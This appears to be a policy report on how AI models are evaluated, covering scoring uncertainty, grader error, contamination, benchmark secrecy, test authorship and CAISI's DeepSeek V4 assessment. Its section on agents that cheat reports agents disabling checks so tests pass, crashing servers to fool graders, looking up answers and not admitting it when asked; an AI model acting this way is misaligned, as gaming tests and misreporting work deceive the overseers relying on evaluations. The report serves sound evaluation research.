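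If a model is still improving when the budget runs out, its score is only a lower bound. UK AISI recommends reporting how the score changes with the budget. But extra budget doesn't always help. On the healthcare benchmark HealthBench, every model levelled off within its usual budget, probably because a model can't check medical advice the way it can check code by running it. The hospital with the chatbot may therefore learn little from paying for a larger test budget.

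Prompts, tools and any safeguards the testers leave on can also affect the result. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. UK AISI acknowledged that its July tests probably slightly underestimated open-weight models, because it hadn't tuned the set-up for them.

Tuning can also inflate a score. If testers adjust their prompts until the model does well on a set of tasks, the prompts may work only on those tasks. The Network therefore advises evaluators to tune on some of the tasks and report results only on the rest. As a rule of thumb, it suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning. This is sensible, but it leaves few tasks for the final test. A 100-task benchmark might leave 25, and a result near 55% would then have an interval of about 35% to 75%. For a decision near a threshold, it would be better to write extra tasks for tuning than to take so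 many from the final test.

### What happened when several governments tested the same model

The Network's members have tested their methods on the same models in joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found three published exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and none since.

In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives their results.

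| Testing body | School maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

When the institutes compared their code for the maths problems, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. Fixing this added 6.3 points to Singapore's score. On the reading test, the American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining the instructions. Its score was 9.4 points above the British one, although each team reported a margin of error of less than half a point. Those margins cover only the variation expected if the same team repeated the same test.

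The American team also tested the model in 14 languages, and it did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples of reasoning that the team supplied were in English for every language, so part of the gap may have come from the test. The second exercise, which included cybersecurity, explored languages further. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers nine languages besides English, from Cantonese to Telugu.

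*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested two models as agents on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. The larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%. Safe behaviour was slightly more common in English overall, but this held only for the larger model.

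Each result came from a single run, so a gap of less than about 11 points between two languages could easily be chance. Translation mistakes sometimes broke the tools. A low score doesn't always mean the agent did something dangerous, because on some tasks an agent that couldn't operate its tools was also scored as failing.

In the cybersecurity part, the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia varied the settings for two open-weight models. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Changing the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference, and more random word choice worsened only one model's results. Doubling the token budget to 5 million barely helped.

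That last finding seems to conflict with UK AISI's 2026 results, but it came from older models. UK AISI says models released since November 2025 make much better use of large budgets. An official who set a fixed budget based on evidence from July 2025 would have been underestimating new models within months.

### Whether the model and the grader are consistent

The cybersecurity teams ran each task ten times. On the easier benchmark, one model passed some runs and failed others on 45 of the 79 tasks, and the other model did so on 39. A single run would have recorded only a pass or a fail for each of those tasks. The uncertainty fell over the first five runs and then levelled off, which is a useful guide to how many runs an average score needs, but five runs are far too few to detect rare dangers.

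*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, by the Princeton researchers whose study found that accuracy had improved faster than reliability, recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement. It adds that agents can fail when someone rewords a request, and that most can't tell which tasks they will get wrong. At the hospital, a nurse who checks every reply can catch some errors in a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, but a chatbot that answers patients directly would have to recognise its own doubtful answers and pass them to a person.

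Some apparent failures are grading errors. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident. When the Princeton team removed questions with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, almost every agent looked better at predicting its own success.

Using language models as graders adds further errors. In the third joint exercise, one model's grades differed from those of human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another's differed on 23% to 41%. Both models were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the human markers. In one case, a grader's output described an agent beginning a harmful task but still labelled the result an outright refusal.

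Suppose that an agent behaves safely in 46% of tasks, about the average for the larger model in that exercise. A grader passes 20% of its unsafe attempts and fails 5% of its safe ones. The measured score is:

46% × 0.95 + 54% × 0.20 ≈ 54.5%

The agent now appears to pass a 50% safety mark. The grader is wrong on only 13% of tasks, a lower error rate than either grader had in any language. Adding more tasks wouldn't remove the bias.

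The percentage of matching verdicts can also flatter a grader. If 90% of answers are safe, two graders who each pass 90% of them at random will agree 82% of the time. Statisticians therefore correct for chance:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no statistic of this kind. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the share may not hold for the whole field. He proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 where the score decides compliance or release. The grader in the example above scores about 0.74, which under his proposal is enough to score safety but not to decide whether a company had complied with the law.

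Caban also argues that errors compound across stages. If the tasks preserve 70% of what the test should measure, the simulated users 80% and the grader 75%, the result preserves at most 42%. He presents this as a heuristic, and such percentages would be hard to measure precisely, but it's a good reason to check every stage.

To check the grader, people re-mark a random sample of answers, and the testers adjust the score by the average difference between the two sets of marks. In the example, re-marking 200 answers would show that the grader was too generous by about 8.5 points, give or take 5. The corrected score would be about 46%, but the uncertainty from the re-marking alone would still extend its range to just above 50%.

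## Should the tests be secret, and who should write them?

In the first joint exercise, the institutes traced Singapore's low maths score to a marking fault only because they could compare their code. The Princeton researchers could not have removed wrongly graded questions without reading them. Publishing a test lets outsiders find mistakes, repeat the work and dispute the result, but it also gives developers the questions. A secret test is harder to train for, but developers and buyers have to trust whoever ran it, even if they doubt the result.

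### Contamination and saturation

Contamination means that test material has got into a model's training data. Developers train on text from much of the internet, so this can happen without anyone intending it. If a model answers every leaked question from memory:

measured score = ability + share leaked × (1 − ability)

A model that can solve 50% of tasks unaided would score 65% if 30% of the tasks had leaked into its training data. A weaker model that can solve 40% would overtake it, scoring 70%, if half had leaked. (These figures are invented, and real models don't retain everything in their training data.) A developer can also train on thousands of questions that merely resemble the benchmark, which would raise the score too but wouldn't show up in a search for leaked text.

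Contamination is hard to prove from scores. On PortBench, a private CAISI test, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 percentage points, compared with 12 on the public SWE-bench Verified. But gaps shrink as scores approach 100%, and on both tests Opus 4.8's odds of success were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's. So the wider gap on PortBench isn't good evidence that GLM-5.2 was trained on the public questions.

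Saturation is a different problem. It occurs when leading models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI gave five models three sets of advanced high-school maths problems, and every score was between 95% and 100%. CAISI used a prompt from GLM's developer, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it, so the prompt affected scores at least as much as the choice of model did. Keeping the problems secret can't prevent saturation if models have become good at this kind of maths.

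### Agents that cheat

An agent with tools can look for the answer during the test, or find a way to get the marks without doing the task. In late 2025, CAISI searched its old test records for such cases. Two of its staff, Hamin and Edelman, defined cheating as exploiting a gap between a task's purpose and how testers built it. Under this definition, an exploit counts as cheating if it stops the score from measuring the skill, even if the model broke no stated rule and didn't intend to deceive anyone.

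| Benchmark | What the agent did | Share of runs that succeeded this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Read a later version of the code, with the fault already fixed | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check so that the automatic tests passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version (known software flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

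CAISI calls the first two rows "solution contamination" and the last two "grader gaming". On one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a carefully built request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it sent a stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic grader counted this as a success. People confirmed each case, but the AI tool that searched the records may have missed others, so the percentages are lower bounds.

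A model can spoil a test by looking up the answers online, even if the benchmark is newer than the model and therefore absent from its training data. According to CAISI's *Background*, the evaluation company Scale AI found that performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a website that hosted many benchmarks.

A rate of 4.8% matters when a score is near a threshold. If a model scored 52% on CVE-Bench and 4.8 points came from crashed servers, its real score would be about 47%. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that does the task as intended can score lower than one that cheats.

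The highest rate was on the one benchmark in the table with private tasks. CAISI had combined some of the public CVE-Bench tasks with private ones of its own, and several models found the same loopholes. The benchmark had only 15 tasks, so this doesn't show that private tests are worse in general, but it does show that secrecy doesn't stop grader gaming. Openness helped here, because the developers of the public CVE-Bench found similar loopholes, closed them and explained how, and CAISI began adopting their fixes.

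Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were common. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess a Cybench answer at least once, and none succeeded. UK AISI later tested five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them tried to cheat. CyberScoop reported that they did not reliably admit it when asked, so testers can't trust a model's account of how it got an answer.

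CAISI's main remedies are to read the records of each run, state the rules clearly and remove opportunities to cheat. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI said it would run coding tests offline and limit internet access in cyber tests to software packages and approved sites. However, real attackers can use the whole internet, so a test with restricted access may understate what they could do with the model. Hidden checks avoid this trade-off because a coding agent can't write special code for test values it doesn't know.

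### Between open and secret

As a compromise, the testing body can publish some tasks and keep the rest secret as a held-out set. Outsiders can then look for faults in the published tasks, and testers can compare a model's scores on the two sets. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 public tasks but only 60 of 100 private ones. The gap is 20 points, give or take about 12, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the testers split the tasks at random, the model was probably trained on the public ones or something very similar.

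Held-out tasks stay private only if nobody records them during testing. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but sent its questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. In principle, its private questions could have reached the American developers but not the Chinese ones. The testing agreements may rule this out, but their terms aren't public. The EU addresses this risk openly by allowing the Commission to have a provider's logging turned off.

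A testing body can also publish its method and keep all the tasks private, which still lets outsiders check a fair amount. CAISI says its private cyber safeguards test consists of 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, but readers can see that this is little evidence of how it would respond to attackers who hide their purpose. CAISI also says its biology test measured whether models answered and in how much detail, but not whether they were right. However, readers can't check whether individual questions are ambiguous or whether the grader makes mistakes.

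A third option is to replace the tasks regularly. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* recommends keeping tests out of training data by writing new ones or heavily disguising old ones. The testing body can then publish the retired tasks for outsiders to check while keeping the current ones private. This is expensive, and a score of 60% on new tasks may not mean the same as 60% on the old ones. Testers can adjust for that by keeping some tasks in both versions, though those tasks will be the most likely to leak.

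For most official purposes, it seems best for testers to publish their method and a sample of the tasks, score models on a private set, and release old tasks once they have replaced them. A regulator that wants to impose a penalty would probably also have to let the company's experts examine the private tasks in confidence.

### NIST's blind-data programme

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in late July 2026, keeps the data secret but publishes the scores. In its road map for the programme, NIST (2026) sets out two ways to take part. A data provider supplies a task and an original dataset that others can't get, and learns how well leading models do on them. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data.

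Participation is voluntary, and anyone who accepts the rules can enter any model that works with NIST's interface. The first three tasks use images and cover quantum dots (tiny structures studied in quantum science), genomics data and events in videos. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the agency protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified.

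The leaderboard will name each eligible model and give its scores with their uncertainty. NIST launched AITE with three tests and results from one model, and wants to expand it over four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas. None of the three tests covers cyber-attacks or weapons, so AITE can't yet help officials classify a dangerous model.

The design might suit the hospital with the chatbot well. The hospital could supply anonymised questions from patients and learn which models answer them best, without publishing the questions or running the tests itself. It might have to wait, because in the early phases NIST will choose data providers by how easy their tests are to add and how much impact they are likely to have.

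Blind data don't stop a developer from entering many versions of a model and advertising the best score. If it entered 20 equally good versions, and each score had an independent random error of about 3 points, the best score would be about 5.6 points too high on average. NIST could limit the number of entries or publish all their scores.

### Classified tests and unpublished results

The NSA's benchmarking process under Executive Order 14409 is at the most secretive extreme, because outsiders can see neither the tasks nor the threshold. There are good reasons to classify some cyber tests. A realistic test might contain unpatched software flaws, and the list of tasks could reveal what American intelligence agencies can do or what they fear. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from catching grading errors, such as counting a crashed server as a successful exploit.

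The NSA's director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a Republican senator's letter to the White House (Budd, 2026). A developer could therefore learn that its model is covered without learning enough to dispute that decision.

A public body can publish results while keeping its tasks secret. UK AISI published its July estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models, which it made using its own tasks and simulated networks. In the United States, the results have become disputed too.

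On 9 June 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials and said CAISI was expected to go on testing internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the instruction to pause.

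Budd wrote to Cairncross and another official on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that its reports had helped American businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. CAISI's next report, an assessment of GLM-5.2, came out on 17 July (NIST, 2026), followed by the joint report on Kimi K3 and a report on GLM-5.3.

These reports are compatible with the Journal's story, since it described a pause and not a permanent ban. Officials most likely lifted the pause after about five weeks or made an exception for Chinese models. All three reports are about Chinese models, as CAISI's other recent reports had been, so they don't show which explanation is right.

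The contents had also changed. In August a Democratic congressman, Khanna (2026), objected that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. This fits the GLM-5.2 assessment, which covers general ability, cyber-attacks, hijacking and safeguards but not political content. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to publish such findings "as appropriate", which left CAISI considerable discretion not to publish them.

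In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, went further and said the centre had stopped publishing its research. This is literally wrong, since NIST lists the GLM-5.3 report from September and the centre published its draft guidance on uplift studies about two weeks after the story. The story may be right about model reports since September, but outsiders can't tell whether the centre has finished any others.

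Delays began before the June order. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while Commerce Department leaders failed to decide what to do with them.

CAISI's responsibilities are not set out in law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so publication depends on whoever is in charge. That may now include Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in about April the commerce secretary invited him and the White House science adviser to help manage the centre. A simple protection would be a rule, made before testing starts, that the centre must publish a summary within a fixed time unless a named official gives a written reason not to.

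### Four ways to get a test written

Who writes a test matters more when the test is secret, because fewer people can catch the author's mistakes. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four approaches. The table adds an example and a likely weakness for each.

| Approach | Example | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government writes the test | CAISI's private test of whether attackers can hijack an agent | Too few expert staff |
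| Government works with a contractor | Scale AI's DualChem | The contractor may have developers as customers |
| Government gives a grant to a third party | A university team building a public benchmark | The team may follow its own research interests |
| Developer writes the test | OpenAI's FrontierScience | The developer has an interest in the result |

Thurnherr and colleagues choose among them by applying nine criteria in two steps to identify organisations that are both capable of writing a given test and suitable for it. They focus particularly on conflicts of interest and on the information and skill needed. These considerations often conflict. For example, a developer knows most about its own model's weaknesses but has the strongest reason to write a test that misses them.

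By this reasoning, two tests in the running example should have different authors. A test of whether a model can help build a chemical weapon needs secret information and shouldn't depend on a developer's goodwill, so government should lead it, perhaps with a contractor. A test of whether a chatbot clearly explains hospital appointments has neither requirement, so a university or a company could write it.

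Officials already use tests written by developers. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with rival models on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience, both of which CAISI credits to OpenAI. There is no sign that this helped GPT-5.5. Two Anthropic models beat it on each test, although one led by only half a point on FrontierScience. Using one competitor's tests is still a poor basis for an official comparison, particularly if a Chinese developer disputes the result.

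Limited budgets push governments towards tests written by outsiders. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend building a market of outside evaluators, with public tools, accreditation, clear guidelines and help arranging access to AI companies.

Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that evaluation organisations are under pressure to show that models can do new and frightening things, because such findings attract attention. Leicht suggests separating the technical work from campaigns to make testing compulsory, so that organisations without a stake in the industry decide which tests to order. A government that specifies the risk before it hires a contractor already does some of this.

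### Scale AI and DualChem

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to assess models on its behalf. The two would develop the criteria together, and smaller developers would get a route to voluntary testing. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, a developer could choose whether to share its results with the institute. That probably made testing more attractive, but it also let developers keep bad results from the government.

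Scale's main business is supplying training data for AI. This gives it relevant skills, since writing good training questions is similar to writing good test questions. But the developers whose models it tests are also possible customers, so it has a reason to keep them happy. There is no public evidence that this incentive has affected its results. A sensible precaution would be to keep the staff and data for government tests separate from the rest of the business.

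The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026, about 20 months later. Experts selected its 600 held-out chemistry questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests, so these questions are realistic ones whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose. The government chose chemistry, and FedScoop reported that Scale sees the policy decisions as the government's job too.

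Scale tested about 30 leading models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Refusals did not become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, although Scale's researchers had expected them to.

Scale's research lead described the project as a study of how much uplift a novice could get. The DualChem question set alone can't measure that, because it doesn't compare novices with and without a model. It is better evidence about what models know and when they refuse, and an agency could use it to choose which models to test in a proper uplift study.

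### European rules on independence

The EU has written down what it will look for in an outside expert. Under Article 3 of the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission must take into account:

- any ownership, governance, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider
- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission
- contracts with the provider under evaluation, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months.

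Experts must declare their interests, stay independent throughout their appointment, keep information confidential and maintain suitable security. The provider can object to an expert, giving reasons. The Commission may end the appointment if a change of circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if the provider's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the legal criteria. The high standard for objections should stop providers from delaying an evaluation with weak ones.

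Under Article 4, the Commission can select experts by publishing a call, keeping a standing list and choosing from it without a new competition. It can also directly appoint members of its scientific panel or use an EU procurement procedure.

These rules are fairly strict, but they don't rule out every expert who has a recent contract with a developer. A company in Scale's position would have to explain any such contracts, and the Commission would have to weigh them. An outright ban would exclude many of the people who know how to test leading models. The rules also leave a gap, since Article 3 doesn't mention a waiting period between finishing the work and taking a job with the provider.

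Thurnherr and colleagues point out that the line between developing a test and conducting one is sometimes blurred. Articles 3 and 4 deal with the people who carry out an evaluation but contain no equivalent rules for those who write the benchmarks. A fully independent expert could therefore test a model with a benchmark that its provider had written. The Commission could close this gap by asking experts to disclose who wrote and paid for each test.

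### When one agency sets the standard and applies it

Under the American order, the NSA's director helps set the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, in her paper for the Federation of American Scientists, objects that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch errors. The Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA also help run the benchmarking, but they too are part of the process that needs checking.

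She proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres have experience in AI and cybersecurity, and their agreements with government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models.

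The centres would have little reason to please OpenAI or Anthropic, but the Department of Defense pays them and the NSA is part of that department. They would be well placed to find a broken grader, but might find it harder to tell their sponsor that its threshold was wrong. Adding one assessor with a different sponsor, or giving a congressional committee access to the assessors' findings, would help.

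Liu accepts that another assessor would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Time may be the bigger problem, because if an assessor needed ten days for each model, that would use up a third of the government's longest early-access period. The centres could avoid most of that delay by checking the tasks, grader and threshold before any model arrives, and reviewing individual decisions only when a score is close to the threshold or a developer disputes it.

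## How did these choices shape the US evaluation of DeepSeek V4?

In April 2026 CAISI, as the American centre was then called, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China. The centre chose the model, built five of the nine benchmarks, ran the tests and combined the scores into a single figure. It published the result on 1 May, about a week after V4 came out, and concluded that V4's capabilities "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months" (CAISI, 2026). Three of the nine benchmarks account for most of that gap.

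### The model and how CAISI ran it

The administration's AI Action Plan directs the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models, and V4 Pro was the latest flagship from the best-known Chinese developer. A rule based on training compute would have made the choice less clear. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, which implies about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. This estimate is 3% below the EU's threshold, but it excludes the training DeepSeek did afterwards.

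DeepSeek called this version a preview. In August it released an update, V4-Pro-0813, with better agent abilities, according to Yicai Global's *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3*. NIST lists no evaluation of the update, so CAISI's figures may be out of date for agent tasks, where V4 did worst.

CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on rented H200 and B200 chips, with DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning. To check its set-up, it repeated the science quiz GPQA-Diamond, for which DeepSeek had reported a score. CAISI and DeepSeek both got about 90%. This is good evidence that the model was running properly, but it doesn't rule out problems in long tasks with tools.

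For those tasks, every model used the same simple agent program and had the same token budget. CAISI counts tokens by a formula that gives less weight to text the model reads than to text it writes:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent would use 930,000 weighted tokens if it wrote 300,000 tokens and read 20 million, of which 1 million were new material and the rest were its own history reread. The limit was 1 million weighted tokens for the hacking puzzles and for PortBench, a programming test, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified.

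The budget may have lowered V4's score more than its rivals'. On SWE-bench Verified, V4 scored 80.6% in DeepSeek's tests, which allowed up to 500 steps, and 74% in CAISI's. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a smaller drop, from 80.8% in DeepSeek's table to 79% in CAISI's tests. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, agent program and budget. DeepSeek's agent program was also very basic, so the budget seems the more likely cause, though some of the difference could be chance.

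### Nine benchmarks in five domains

Two of the benchmarks were not public. One was PortBench, built by CAISI, in which an agent rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language and is scored on the share of hidden test cases the new version passes. The other, supplied by the ARC Prize Foundation, was a set of abstract reasoning puzzles that a few outside organisations may have seen. Another benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles from an Arizona State University platform.

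| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 | V4's gap to GPT-5.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) | 39 |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% | 34 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% | 7 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% | 33 |
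| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% | 6 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% | 5 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% | 3 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% | 0 |
| All | Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 | 460 |

CAISI says it committed to the suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. Such a commitment prevents testers from running 20 benchmarks and reporting only the nine that suit them. However, CAISI's report doesn't cite a dated public copy of the list, so readers have to take its word for this. Testers could also use what they learned from earlier Chinese models to choose the list before testing V4. Five of the nine benchmarks, including the three with the widest gaps, were missing from the suite CAISI had used for Kimi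 K2 Thinking five months earlier. The reason for the change was most likely innocent, since nearly every model had scored between 85% and 90% on MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks CAISI dropped, which made it less useful for comparing them.

### From nine scores to one

To combine the scores, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. As in the statistical models in NIST AI 800-3, success depends on the gap between a model's ability and a task's difficulty:

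success probability = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*)

When a model's ability equals a test's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark. If a new model is tested only on hard benchmarks, the method can still estimate its ability, because other models' results show how hard those benchmarks are.

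CAISI chose this version of the theory because it was simple and predicted results well. However, the formula represents each model's ability as a single number. V4 was slightly better than Opus 4.6 at mathematics and much worse at hacking, so its estimated ability relative to Opus falls somewhere between those two results. Less than two weeks earlier, Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, had similarly criticized treating the gap between open and closed models as a single distance.

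The overall scores use a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in score ÷ 400)

GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than V4, so its odds of solving a task are 10^1.15, or about 14, times V4's. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), V4's odds are about 1 to 14, a success rate of about 7%.

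A 14-fold difference in odds can correspond to a much smaller difference in the number of tasks solved. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy, and V4 solves 93% of them while GPT-5.5 solves 99.5%. On the hard half, V4 solves 7% and GPT-5.5 solves 50%. The odds differ by a factor of about 14 in each half, but overall V4 solves 50% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solves 75%, or about 1.5 times as many.

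### How 460 points became eight months

CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date and drew one straight trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI explained that a model counts as leading if it is more capable than every earlier model from its country, and that the lines start with OpenAI's o1, the first of the leading models built to reason at length. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in time:

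lag in months = gap in points ÷ points the American line gains per month

Readers can roughly check the figure without the chart. CAISI rated V4 level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 came out at almost the same time as V4. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the American frontier gained 460 points in eight and a half months, or about 54 a month. At that rate, every 100 points of error in V4's score would change the figure by nearly two months.

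The stated margins of error are much smaller than that, at 28 points each for V4 and GPT-5.5. Together they would change the lag by less than a month either way. They don't include the effect of choosing other benchmarks.

### The benchmarks that made the difference

V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on three benchmarks and by no more than 7 on the other six. CAISI gave each domain equal weight, and those three benchmarks carry about half the total weight because two of them are the only test in their domain. A simple average with the same domain weights puts V4 about 20 points behind. CAISI's own calculation is more complicated and includes older benchmarks that V4 wasn't tested on. Leaving out any one of the three benchmarks reduces the gap in the simple average to 15 to 17 points, and leaving out all three reduces it to about 5.

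Weighting each domain equally is reasonable. Otherwise the three sets of school mathematics problems, which hardly separate these models any more, would count three times as much as hacking. But the headline result then depends heavily on whether abstract puzzles should make up a fifth of the total.

The comparison with GPT-5 also depends on the newer tests. Four of the nine benchmarks were in the suite CAISI used in November 2025, and V4 beat the GPT-5 scores CAISI reported then on all four, including SWE-bench Verified (74% against 63%) and OTIS-AIME (97% against 92%). The set-up may have changed between the two evaluations. Still, something else must have lowered V4's overall result to GPT-5's level, and readers can't see what because CAISI's table of scores omits GPT-5.

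The July report also suggests that the choice of benchmarks affects the result. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, a model about six months older. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 on seven of the eight benchmarks they shared and led by seven points on the eighth, a set of hacking puzzles. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with an American model four months newer than the one it had matched with V4. By then CAISI had dropped the ARC puzzles and added a test of writing exploits, so the change of tests may explain part of the apparent catching-up.

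### What DeepSeek reported

CAISI contrasted its result with DeepSeek's own data, which CAISI interpreted as showing V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models then about two months old. DeepSeek's scores appear to support that reading. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on the programming test LiveCodeBench (93.5% against 88.8%) and came close to it on Humanity's Last Exam (37.7% against 40.0%), though GPT-5.4 was well ahead of V4 on Apex, a hard mathematics set (54.1% against 38.3%).

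DeepSeek's conclusions were more modest than its table. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model's reasoning "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best. On agent tasks, DeepSeek's internal tests placed it above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and near Opus 4.5, which was five months old. The real disagreement was therefore between a lag of three to six months and one of eight, a much smaller difference than between two and eight. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, experts at the Council on Foreign Relations thought DeepSeek's estimate broadly fitted an American lead of about seven months. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the gap felt wider than DeepSeek admitted.

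CAISI's results may differ from DeepSeek's because V4 was weaker at hacking, long programming jobs and unfamiliar puzzles, and DeepSeek's report contained fewer tests of these. CAISI stressed that its suite included non-public benchmarks, which might suggest instead that V4 had seen the public questions in training. That explanation is less simple, and CAISI's table gives it only weak support, since the widest gap was on the hacking puzzles, which CAISI describes as a public benchmark.

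### Objections to the method

Brand and Lambert (2026) made the most detailed criticism in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. They traced the large gap to the same three benchmarks and raised a problem with each.

PortBench is private, which protects it from contamination but stops outsiders from checking it for faults. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish an in-depth description of PortBench and a fuller account of its statistical method. The July report added a little on both, but NIST's list of the centre's publications still includes neither document. These documents could explain, for example, how PortBench's partial marks fit into a formula for tasks that a model either solves or doesn't.

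V4's score of 32% on the hacking puzzles is an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of them. It used item response theory to estimate V4's ability from those puzzles and then predict its chance of solving the rest. This is a respectable technique, similar to one used in computerised exams. But CAISI did not say how many puzzles it ran or why it left some out, and when it reprinted the score in July, this was the only V4 score without a margin of error. If the true score were 42%, the simple weighted gap would fall from 20 points to 18.

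Independent evidence also suggests that V4 was weak at hacking. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI tested V4 on a simulated company network and found that it got less far than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the cyber frontier even when new.

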